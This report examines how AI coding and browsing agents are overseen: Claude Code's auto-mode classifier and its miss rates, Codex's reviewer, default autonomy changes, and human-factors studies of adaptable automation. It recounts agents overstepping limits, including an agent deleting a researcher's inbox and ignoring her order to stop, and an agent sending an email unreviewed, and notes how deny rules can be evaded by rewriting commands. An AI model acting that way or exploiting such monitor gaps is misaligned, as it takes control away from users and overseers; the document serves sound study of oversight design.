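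The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence the classifier's decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions for the agent. A separate check scans that material and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

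So the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reconsiders it with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 actions from the daily work of Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

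The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and added rules, so these figures may be out of date.

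By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, running code straight from the internet, updating a live system, and irreversibly deleting files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install software the project already lists and to upload changes to the project's own repository.

Users can adjust these limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to upload anything, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies. Lifting a block requires a more specific instruction. For example, "You can force-push" does not give the agent permission to overwrite a branch's history, because the user has to name the branch. The permission normally covers a single action. Some blocks, such as those on sending secrets to outsiders, remain in force whatever the user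 says.

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to approval prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users cannot change these limits. Approving the next prompted action turns auto mode back on. Claude Code originally ended unattended runs at this point because there was no one to prompt. By November 2026, it instead refused the action and let the agent continue.

When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command, because matching commands would skip the classifier. Narrower "allow" rules stay in force.

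Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who turns it on to avoid approval prompts therefore gets fewer questions about what she meant. This is unfortunate because the classifier's errors were mostly about what the user had meant to allow. It would be better to let users set approval prompts and clarifying questions separately.

### How Codex's reviewer differs

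OpenAI released an automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026 and describes it as an intermediate option between Codex's default settings and full access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, and a second agent answers most of the requests to exceed them that would otherwise go to the user.

That reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier because it normally receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. Tool outputs could let the reviewer confirm that a job number came from a real list, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do, but they can also contain an attacker's instructions. Each design has a different weakness, and the descriptions of the designs do not show which is safer overall.

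The reviewer rates the risk of each request. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation, and refuses critical ones. After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action refused. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again. The user therefore cannot make some decisions unless she leaves this mode or does the job herself.

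### Who moves the default

Auto mode began as an option that Team customers could try (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through its API or another company's cloud, kept manual approval for the time being. People who had already chosen a default kept it, though some would be asked once whether to switch.

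On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Sessions at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still started in Manual mode.

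Anthropic justified the change with tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI was more cautious as of September 2026. It recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of its desktop app had to enable the other two modes in the settings before selecting them.

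As Tesla did with its cars, Anthropic changed the default level of autonomy. Users who never opened their settings went from approving most commands themselves to having a model do it. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, and one key press returns the session to Manual mode. Users can still change the setting, but for many of them the agent's autonomy now depends on whether they read and act on that notice.

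Anthropic restricts who else can raise the agent's level of autonomy. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if it selects auto or bypass mode, because otherwise a stranger's project could give the agent more freedom as soon as someone opened it.

### Browsers, apps and unattended work

Claude in Chrome, which operates websites for the user, has three modes that resemble those of the coding agents. According to Anthropic, in "Manually approve" the program asks before each action, in "Automatically approve" it checks each action and asks when necessary, and in "Skip all approvals" it acts without asking or checking. Anthropic previously called the first mode "Ask before acting" and the last "Act without asking". The new name for the last mode is clearer because it shows that the mode removes a safeguard as well as interruptions.

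ChatGPT's settings for connected apps depend on the kind of action. OpenAI lists options such as "Always ask", which makes ChatGPT ask before reading information or making changes, and "Allow read actions", which lets it read without asking. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the second option automates gathering information but not acting on it. The settings cannot override an employer's policy.

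A shopping assistant also needs to treat spending money differently from other changes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a prototype that groups actions by their consequences. In the version for users, the categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user sets each category to "allow", "ask" or "never", so if spending is set to "ask", the agent asks before every purchase, whichever shop's tool it uses. A language model classifies each tool from its name and description, and the prototype asks the user when the classification is uncertain. If the model were confident but wrong, the prototype would still apply the wrong rule.

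Scheduled agents may run when nobody is there to approve their actions. Unattended Claude Code runs now start in Manual mode unless the user chooses another, and the program blocks any action that needs approval unless it was approved in advance, so a scheduled job may finish only part of its work. ChatGPT Pulse mostly avoids this problem because it delivers a briefing and leaves any action to the user.

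### Instructions and enforced limits

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

Her instruction was text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced it. An enforced limit is a check that runs outside the model and examines each proposed action before it takes effect. Claude Code's permission rules work this way. Anthropic explains that instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Asking the agent in chat to switch permission modes also has no effect.

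A rule requiring approval for deletions, applied between the agent and the mailbox, would have stopped the agent before it deleted the first message. A sandbox on the researcher's computer might not have helped. If the messages were on a mail server the agent was allowed to use, deleting them would not have crossed the sandbox's boundary.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is stronger than an ordinary instruction but weaker than a permission rule. A second model, called the classifier, checks the agent's actions against the limit. But the classifier reads the limit from the conversation each time, and Claude Code may remove it when condensing a long conversation to make room. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

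Even "deny" rules have gaps, because they match the text of a command, and there may be another way to write the same command. A sandbox blocks forbidden file changes however the command is written, but it doesn't check whether a permitted change is what the user wants, so it will let an agent delete the wrong folder inside the project.

Instructions remain useful because they can express wishes that no rule covers, such as keeping anything that looks personal. The researcher could have used an instruction to describe which messages to delete and a rule to make the agent show her each one before deleting it. With several hundred messages, though, she would have had as many prompts to answer and might have stopped reading them carefully long before the end.

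## What operators do when they can choose the level of automation

Claude Code and Codex let users choose from a list of modes, much as older control systems let operators choose from a list of automation levels. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have observed how operators make these choices since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In most of these experiments on adaptable automation, the researchers set how often the automation is right, so they can compare the levels people choose with the levels that work best.

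### A favourite level

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (Sauer and Chavaillaz, 2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace. The simulation offered up to six levels of automation. About 95 per cent of the operators clearly favoured one level, using it more than half the time. They strongly preferred levels in the middle of the scale to those at either end. Most rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved a small step.

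Operators may keep to one level out of habit, or because it is sensible when the work changes little. These figures fit either explanation.

Being in the middle of the scale does not by itself make a level popular. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, asked 36 students to pick out briefly flashed lines from longer-lasting ones, and short tones from longer ones. A program also judged every line and tone, and it was right 90 per cent of the time. The students could switch between four levels as often as they liked:

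- **Manual.** The student judged everything alone.
- **Person first.** She answered, saw the program's answer, and could then change her own.
- **Shared.** She worked in the person-first way for lines and tones on the left, and in the program-first way for those on the right.
- **Program first.** The program answered, and she had three seconds to veto it.

The students hardly used the shared level. Thropp and colleagues suggest that working out a strategy for it took extra effort. The students showed no statistically significant preference among the other three levels.

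The researchers had chosen the students so that half scored low and half scored high on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to concentrate and to shift attention between tasks. The low scorers spent about 48 per cent of their time at the program-first level and 10 per cent working manually. The high scorers leaned more towards manual work, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling preference "inversely proportional" to attentional control.

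### When the favourite is not the best

In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues gave 32 other students the same tasks but no choice. Half had to work person-first throughout and half program-first. The researchers scored everyone with *d*′ ("d-prime"), which takes account of both the targets a person catches and the false alarms she raises:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The program caught 90 per cent of the targets and raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of the rest, so its *d*′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0.

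| Who made the final decision | Average *d*′ |
|---|---|
| The program, with nobody vetoing it | 2.56 |
| Students held at program-first | 2.27 |
| Students held at person-first | 1.77 |
| Students free to choose their level | About 1.65 |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that people did better when they could not choose the level of automation. The evidence is weakened by the fact that it compares two separate experiments. The averages also count different answers. The average for students who could choose includes the answers they gave before seeing the program's answers, while the other averages include only final answers.

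The comparison within the second experiment is firmer because Thropp and colleagues randomly assigned its students to the two levels. Those at program-first did significantly better, but the students who could choose did not favour that level. Even those assigned to program-first would have scored higher on average if they had never used the veto, because the program was better at the task than they were.

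*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found a similar shortfall among 127 people using a diagnostic aid. They consistently did worse than if they had made the best use of its advice, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

The popular middle levels are not always the most effective. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a control task with 30 participants in which performance was worse when people and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

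Training may help operators decide when to use automation. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had people use a machine-learning aid while collecting evidence about the movements of ships. At first, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both than the training had required, but still performed better than on trials without the aid. Some of that improvement may have come from the aid itself rather than from what they had learned about when to use it.

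### Who should do the switching

Choosing a level takes attention, which may be scarce when an operator needs help. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested this with students doing three tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on a target, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had missed. Only the joystick task could switch to automatic.

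In the first experiment, a computer did the switching. It measured electrical activity in the student's brain through electrodes on the scalp and calculated a score for how engaged she was:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

In the first experiment, the computer switched a joystick task on and off to keep a student's engagement steady. Every two seconds, it updated a score based on the strengths of her faster brain waves (beta) and slower ones (alpha and theta). In the second experiment, other students did the switching themselves by pressing the space bar, which made the joystick task automatic for ten seconds.

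In both experiments, half of the students had no influence over the switching, and each received the same schedule as a student who did. This separates the effect of choosing from the effect of having automation. In the second experiment, the students who pressed the space bar to get help rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for those who received the same help without asking. The students in control also made larger errors with the fuel tanks. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to ask for help had become a fourth task.

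The students whose brain activity controlled the switching rated their workload at 58.6. Workload was the only measure on which they differed significantly from the students who used the space bar, and the two groups performed about equally well.

Some of the extra burden probably came from the design, since anyone who wanted a minute's relief had to press the space bar six times. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period of automation might have suited people better. Most students used automation for only about 7 per cent of the time, though some used it for up to 40 per cent. Those who pressed the bar more often also steered worse, but pressing it may not have harmed their steering, since students who were struggling had more reason to ask for help.

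A 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues, discussed in Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), was more favourable to user control. Thirty-six people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, sometimes in noisy conditions. One group chose the level of automation themselves. For a second group, the system changed the level in response to events, and for a third, it did so when their performance dropped. Those who chose for themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level changed when they did badly reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. However, none of the three arrangements clearly improved performance.

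The two results are compatible if the burden of choosing depends on how often people must choose. Bailey's students had to decide again every ten seconds while steering, whereas a choice in a slower industrial process can last much longer.

The system can also notice that help might be useful and leave the decision to the person. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 24 qualified US Army aviators. A program estimated each pilot's workload from a model and handed tasks over either with the pilot's consent or without it. When the handoffs were voluntary, the pilots understood the situation better, and their trust in the automation and reliance on it were better calibrated. They worked harder when the display explained the automation's state and reasons. The best combination was a plain display with voluntary handoffs.

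Johnson pooled 35 experiments that compared changeable levels of automation with a fixed level or with manual work. Changeable levels improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5. These figures combine systems in which the user changed the level with systems that changed it themselves, so they suggest that changeable levels are useful but don't show whether the user or the system should change them.

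### What prompts people to change

Two recent studies tested what leads people to hand over more of a task or ask an aid for more information. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) let 17 military aviators automate any of four tasks, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. The automation was right 70 per cent of the time in some trials and 90 per cent in others.

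Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each mission. A program recommended one and was right 80 per cent of the time. The students could not change how much the program did, but in some blocks of missions they could choose how fully it explained its advice.

| What changed | Study | What people did |
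|---|---|---|
| They had two tasks instead of one | Thropp and colleagues | Time at the program-first level rose from 30 to 41 per cent |
| Their workload was higher | Ranes and colleagues | They accepted more of the system's prompts to automate |
| They reported more trust in automation | Ranes and colleagues | They did not use it more |
| They expected a mission to be difficult | Tatasciore and colleagues | They asked for fuller explanations more often |
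| A mistake would lose them more money | Tatasciore and colleagues | They asked for fuller explanations on 40 per cent of missions, compared with 37 per cent, which could be chance |

In a related experiment with 60 people, on the same industrial simulator as the 2012 experiment, operators also chose higher levels of automation when they had to work in noise.

People in these experiments mostly based their choices on how hard the work was. The evidence that they ignored risk comes from a single experiment, in which the worst outcome was losing part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Fuller explanations did not help the students tell good advice from bad, so the students lost little by not asking for them.

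Pilots may also want different levels for different parts of a job. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites an experiment in which pilots could switch between four ways of controlling several drones, from manual flying to named plays. They asked for more flexibility, including using several modes within one task. The shared level in Thropp's experiment offered something similar and was unpopular, but it divided the work between left and right regardless of what the students found easy or hard.

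### When a high level fails

A high level of automation can be the best choice until the automation makes a mistake. The operator then has to take over a job she has not been doing and may not have followed closely. She may have lost what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Johnson summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues as finding that higher levels of automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but that they weaken situation awareness and make people worse at recovering from failures. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes Onnasch and colleagues' name for this, the "lumberjack effect" (the higher the tree, the further it falls).

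The benefit of a high level therefore depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a high level saves an operator 10 minutes whenever a job goes well, but she needs 50 minutes longer to recover from a failure than she would have if she had stayed involved. If *f* is the share of jobs that fail, the two levels are equal when

10 × (1 − *f*) = 50 × *f*

This gives *f* = 10/60, or one job in six. The high level of automation is better only when the failure rate is below that. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for Horvitz's threshold.

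Reliable automation can also make people less likely to notice a failure. In Bailey's second experiment, students found 90.9 per cent of the faults the automatic system missed when it missed 35 per cent of all faults, but only 79.6 per cent when it missed 10 per cent. The more reliable system still left fewer faults uncorrected, because it missed far fewer.

Which part of the work the computer takes over also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered poorly because the computer carried out the actions. When it chose between options instead, they had a lower workload and better situation awareness.

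Changing the level over time may reduce the problem by returning some of the work to the operator at intervals. Johnson found a modest benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations for safety, a category that included awareness and recovery from failure. Only two of the 35 experiments tested whether people could still do the job by hand afterwards. One found no difference and the other a slight decline. Neither followed people for the months or years over which a pilot or programmer might lose a skill.

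### From simulators to AI agents

Many of these results come from students doing unfamiliar tasks for a few hours. The military aviators behaved like the students in some ways, such as automating more when they were busy, but the two studies included only 41 aviators in total.

The bigger difference is that experimenters set the failure rate of a simulator's automation. Tatasciore and colleagues also told their students after every mission whether the program's advice had been right. An AI agent's failure rate varies by task and may change with each new model, and its user may not discover a mistake for days. The user therefore cannot easily tell whether the agent's failure rate is above or below a threshold like one job in six.

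In *To Use or Not to Use*, the experiment closest to ordinary AI use, 508 people decided online when to use a generative AI tool. When the researchers varied how long the tool took, some people gave up on it when it would still have helped, and others waited longer than was worthwhile. People made similar errors when the researchers varied how often the tool was wrong. However, they were deciding whether to use the tool, not how much freedom to give it.

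The burden of choosing probably matters less when a programmer sets a mode once at the start of a session. Bailey's students had to decide repeatedly while doing something else, more like a user who answers an agent's approval prompts throughout a session.

The finding most likely to carry over is that people settle on one level and move away from it in small steps. If users of coding agents do the same, many will stay in or near the mode they start with, so the maker's default will be very influential. The default may matter even more than in the laboratory, because Thropp's students practised at every level before they chose, while someone new to Claude Code may have tried only the mode it opened in.

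Simulator operators could often reasonably stay at one level of automation for an hour because each decision resembled the last. An agent's actions vary much more in how much harm they can do, so staying at one level is riskier with an agent unless the mode or the user's standing rules account for this.

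## Whether autonomy settings follow the risk of the task

Researchers have studied whether people give agents less freedom when more is at stake. Some asked people what they would allow, and others recorded what people allowed in practice.

### What following the risk would mean

The risk of an action depends on how likely it is to go wrong, how bad the result would be (severity), whether someone could undo it (reversibility), and whether it would reach other people before the user could correct it (visibility). These factors can vary separately. Deleting the only copy of a private photograph is irreversible, but nobody else notices. A wrong total in a draft budget could do serious harm later, but the user can still fix it. A tactless email to a client reaches someone else and cannot be recalled, though the harm may be modest.

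Ratings often merge features such as reversibility and the extent of harm into one score. When Anthropic graded the harm in some Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, a fully reversible action inside the user's workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A small, irreversible mistake that other people see has no obvious place on that scale.

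A simple measure separates general caution from caution about risky actions:

*G* = share of risky actions the user approves beforehand − share of harmless actions she approves beforehand

Suppose the email agent performs 200 actions in a morning, five of which send a message or pay an invoice. The gap is the percentage of those five that require the user's approval minus the percentage of the other 195 that do. It is 0 percentage points whether she approves every action or lets them all run without approval, and 100 if the agent asks only before it sends or pays. By this measure, even a very careful user may not be adjusting her oversight to the risk. The measure misses one sensible precaution, which is to let the agent run freely only on a machine where it can do no damage.

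### What people say they want

In surveys, people mostly say they want more control over riskier tasks. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 people four versions of a household robot: one that decided for itself how to do a task, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one operated remotely by a professional, and one operated by the user. Participants ranked the four for jobs such as watering plants, fetching medicine after surgery, and making a snack for a child with allergies. Their preference for robots that gave them control was significantly stronger for high-risk jobs such as the snack.

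Yang and colleagues varied the risk of the task, whereas earlier studies had varied its complexity. They point out that sorting medicine bottles is easy but a mistake could be serious.

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how much in control each robot would make them feel. Compared with a robot they operated themselves, one that acted alone on what they had taught it scored about 0.9 lower, one that acted alone on the manufacturer's programming about 1.9 lower, and one that a stranger operated 2.0 lower. People therefore minded a robot acting alone much less when they had taught it what to do. The nearest equivalent in an agent is a standing rule that the user writes herself. The participants were all between 18 and 34 and were imagining robots they had hardly ever used.

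Software practitioners gave similar answers about real agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use tools such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1 per cent were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other kinds of access. About four in five were more willing to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access, and 69.2 per cent were less willing to let it delete files.

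Many also said there were things they would never allow: access to sensitive data (61.7 per cent), access to email or other personal information (58.9 per cent), and administrator rights over the whole computer (56.1 per cent). Only 23.4 per cent said they would never let an agent delete anything, perhaps because developers usually keep backups. One interviewee who worried about deletion relied on backups and version control so that mistakes could be undone.

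### Sending an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tried to find out which feature of risk matters most. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, for five everyday jobs. After each job, the students answered several questions about it on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
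|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Demand for approval was lowest in the job with the highest stakes, where the agent only identified the right file and left the student to hand it in. In the email job, the agent sent the message without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a problem. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused before sending it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job adequately.

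The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action, and suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others do. The first claim is well supported. The second is harder to establish because, as the researchers acknowledge, the email differed from the other jobs in several ways. The students also thought the email job had gone worst, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. And the students gave their ratings just after the agent had surprised them, which is different from choosing a setting before anything has happened.

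Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file when they had only asked for a plan. Saving the file was harmless and easy to undo, so surprise alone can make people uneasy.

### Preferences that have little to do with risk

People also keep work for themselves because they like it, or because they think a person ought to do it. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated how much collaboration with an AI system each task would need on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where the agent does everything, to H5, where the agent cannot work without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts rated what was technically feasible.

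Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9 per cent of the tasks. For 47.5 per cent, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they wanted less. The most common preference was H3, an equal partnership, which led in 47 of the 104 occupations.

Shao and colleagues asked what it would take to complete a task *effectively*, so a worker could rate a dangerous but simple job at H1. Communication with other people was the feature that most distinguished the tasks workers placed at H5. Workers were also less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. The scale is therefore better at showing what kind of partnership people want than how they would handle a risky action.

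The level workers choose in a survey also may not predict how they use a tool. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in the winter of 2024–25, though some of those occupations may be small, and a chatbot is not an agent.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, found a similar pattern among 448 developers at Microsoft. The developers described in their own words where they did and did not want AI, and three language models used fixed rules to sort the answers into five levels of autonomy. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models. The typical answer let AI produce the work as long as the developer approved it. In 26 per cent of answers, AI could go ahead without needing approval.

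How much a task mattered to the developer and the project made no significant difference to how much autonomy developers gave AI. They gave it significantly less on tasks they enjoyed and saw as part of who they were, and many wanted to keep mentoring entirely human. They accepted more autonomy for testing, code review and security than for writing code, although a security mistake can be very serious. Choudhuri and colleagues explain that checking is already part of such work. An AI tool that flags possible faults adds a safeguard, and the developers usually kept the final review.

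The autonomy that developers accepted varied more between people than between tasks. The kind of work, the developers' attitudes to it, their experience and their tolerance for risk together explained about 7 per cent of the variation. Adding each person's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49 per cent. A developer who accepts high autonomy on one task is likely to accept it on the next, much as operators in simulators settled on favourite levels.

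### When the agent follows the risk instead

If the program decides when to ask for approval, its requests can follow the risk even when the user never changes her settings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people. Participants supplied real personal information, including some they did not want others to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. It asked one group for approval before sending every message, never asked a second group, and asked a third only when a separate model detected something sensitive.

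People in the third group trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than those who had to approve every message. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer decisions to make, and they were better at spotting leaks of their information. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly from those who approved everything.

A gap that follows the risk may therefore suit people better than either extreme. But the participants did not choose the arrangement, and the result depends on how well the detector identifies risks. The detector looked only for sensitive information, so it would not have stopped an agent from agreeing to a holiday its user could not afford.

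### What Claude Code users did

The largest study of behaviour is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. It uses records from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. In the API records, the company sees only single tool calls, such as one file edit or one message sent.

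| What Anthropic measured | Records | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Claude Code | About 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | API | 67% on the most complex tasks | 87% on the simplest |
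| Length of the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers from this that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

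Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Most of its stops came from doubt about how to do the job. It was offering a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of stops and collecting test results or other diagnostic information in 21 per cent. Vague requests accounted for 13 per cent, missing passwords or access for 12 per cent, and approval before an action for 11 per cent. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

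Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), which could include preventing harm. The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Others had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they needed.

### The map of risk and autonomy

Anthropic also had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from the API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. It grouped similar actions and plotted each group's average scores. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. These are some of the groups Anthropic listed as having unusually high risk or autonomy:

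| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders to participants | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

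Anthropic believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. Without that row, the table suggests that people give AI less autonomy on riskier work, but this pattern could come entirely from how Anthropic chose the groups. It took them from a list of the riskiest groups and a list of the most autonomous ones. Even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, few groups would be extreme on both, so the riskiest groups would mostly have ordinary autonomy scores, and the most autonomous groups would mostly be low-risk.

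The full map has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that few groups combine high risk with high autonomy, but this is weak evidence of caution if risky groups are rare to begin with. In a hypothetical case where 2 per cent of groups were risky and half of all groups were highly autonomous, only 1 per cent would be both, even if nobody considered risk.

The risk scores also do not match the definition above. Cryptocurrency trades and meeting reminders both scored low, although a real trade is hard to reverse and a reminder reaches other people at once. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

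According to its estimates, 73 per cent of tool calls had a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 of the calls sampled, were irreversible. These overall percentages do not show whether human involvement depends on reversibility. That would require comparing involvement in the 8,000 irreversible calls with involvement in the rest.

### Complexity is not risk

The fall in human involvement from 87 to 67 per cent as tasks become more complex does not necessarily mean that people supervise dangerous tasks less, because complex tasks are not always more dangerous. Anthropic's examples of complex tasks are finding unknown security flaws and writing a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine. The first could be dangerous, but a faulty compiler on a programmer's own laptop does little harm. A mistake in a one-step task, such as paying the wrong invoice, can do more.

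An average over many actions also doesn't show which ones a person saw. Suppose a complex job takes 100 actions, five of them risky, and a person is involved in 67. Involvement is 67 per cent whether she sees all five risky actions or none of them, but *G* is very different. If she sees none, *G* is about −71 points, because she sees 67 of the 95 harmless actions. If she sees all five, *G* is about 35 points, because she also sees 62 of the 95 harmless actions.

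Claude rated both complexity and involvement. In a sample that Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. The percentages are therefore upper limits. If that mistake is more common on simple tasks, the real difference between simple and complex tasks is smaller than 20 points.

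Anthropic was also studying its own product. Its privacy rules prevented even its researchers from reading the underlying conversations, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The company has a commercial interest in longer unsupervised runs, and in the study it advises governments against requiring approval for every action. Nobody independent has confirmed the figures, several of which Anthropic itself qualifies, but these concerns are no reason to dismiss them.

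### Monitoring or habit

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a shift to a form of supervision that suits long tasks better. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rival explanation is that people find approving prompts tedious, get used to harmless ones, and eventually turn the prompts off. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. If so, the extra interruptions would come from impatience, or from people giving the agent harder work that needs more correcting.

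A rough calculation helps to test the first reading. Suppose people who approve everything automatically interrupt *a* per cent of turns, others interrupt *b* per cent, and neither rate changes with experience. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20 to 40 per cent while interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 5 and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 9

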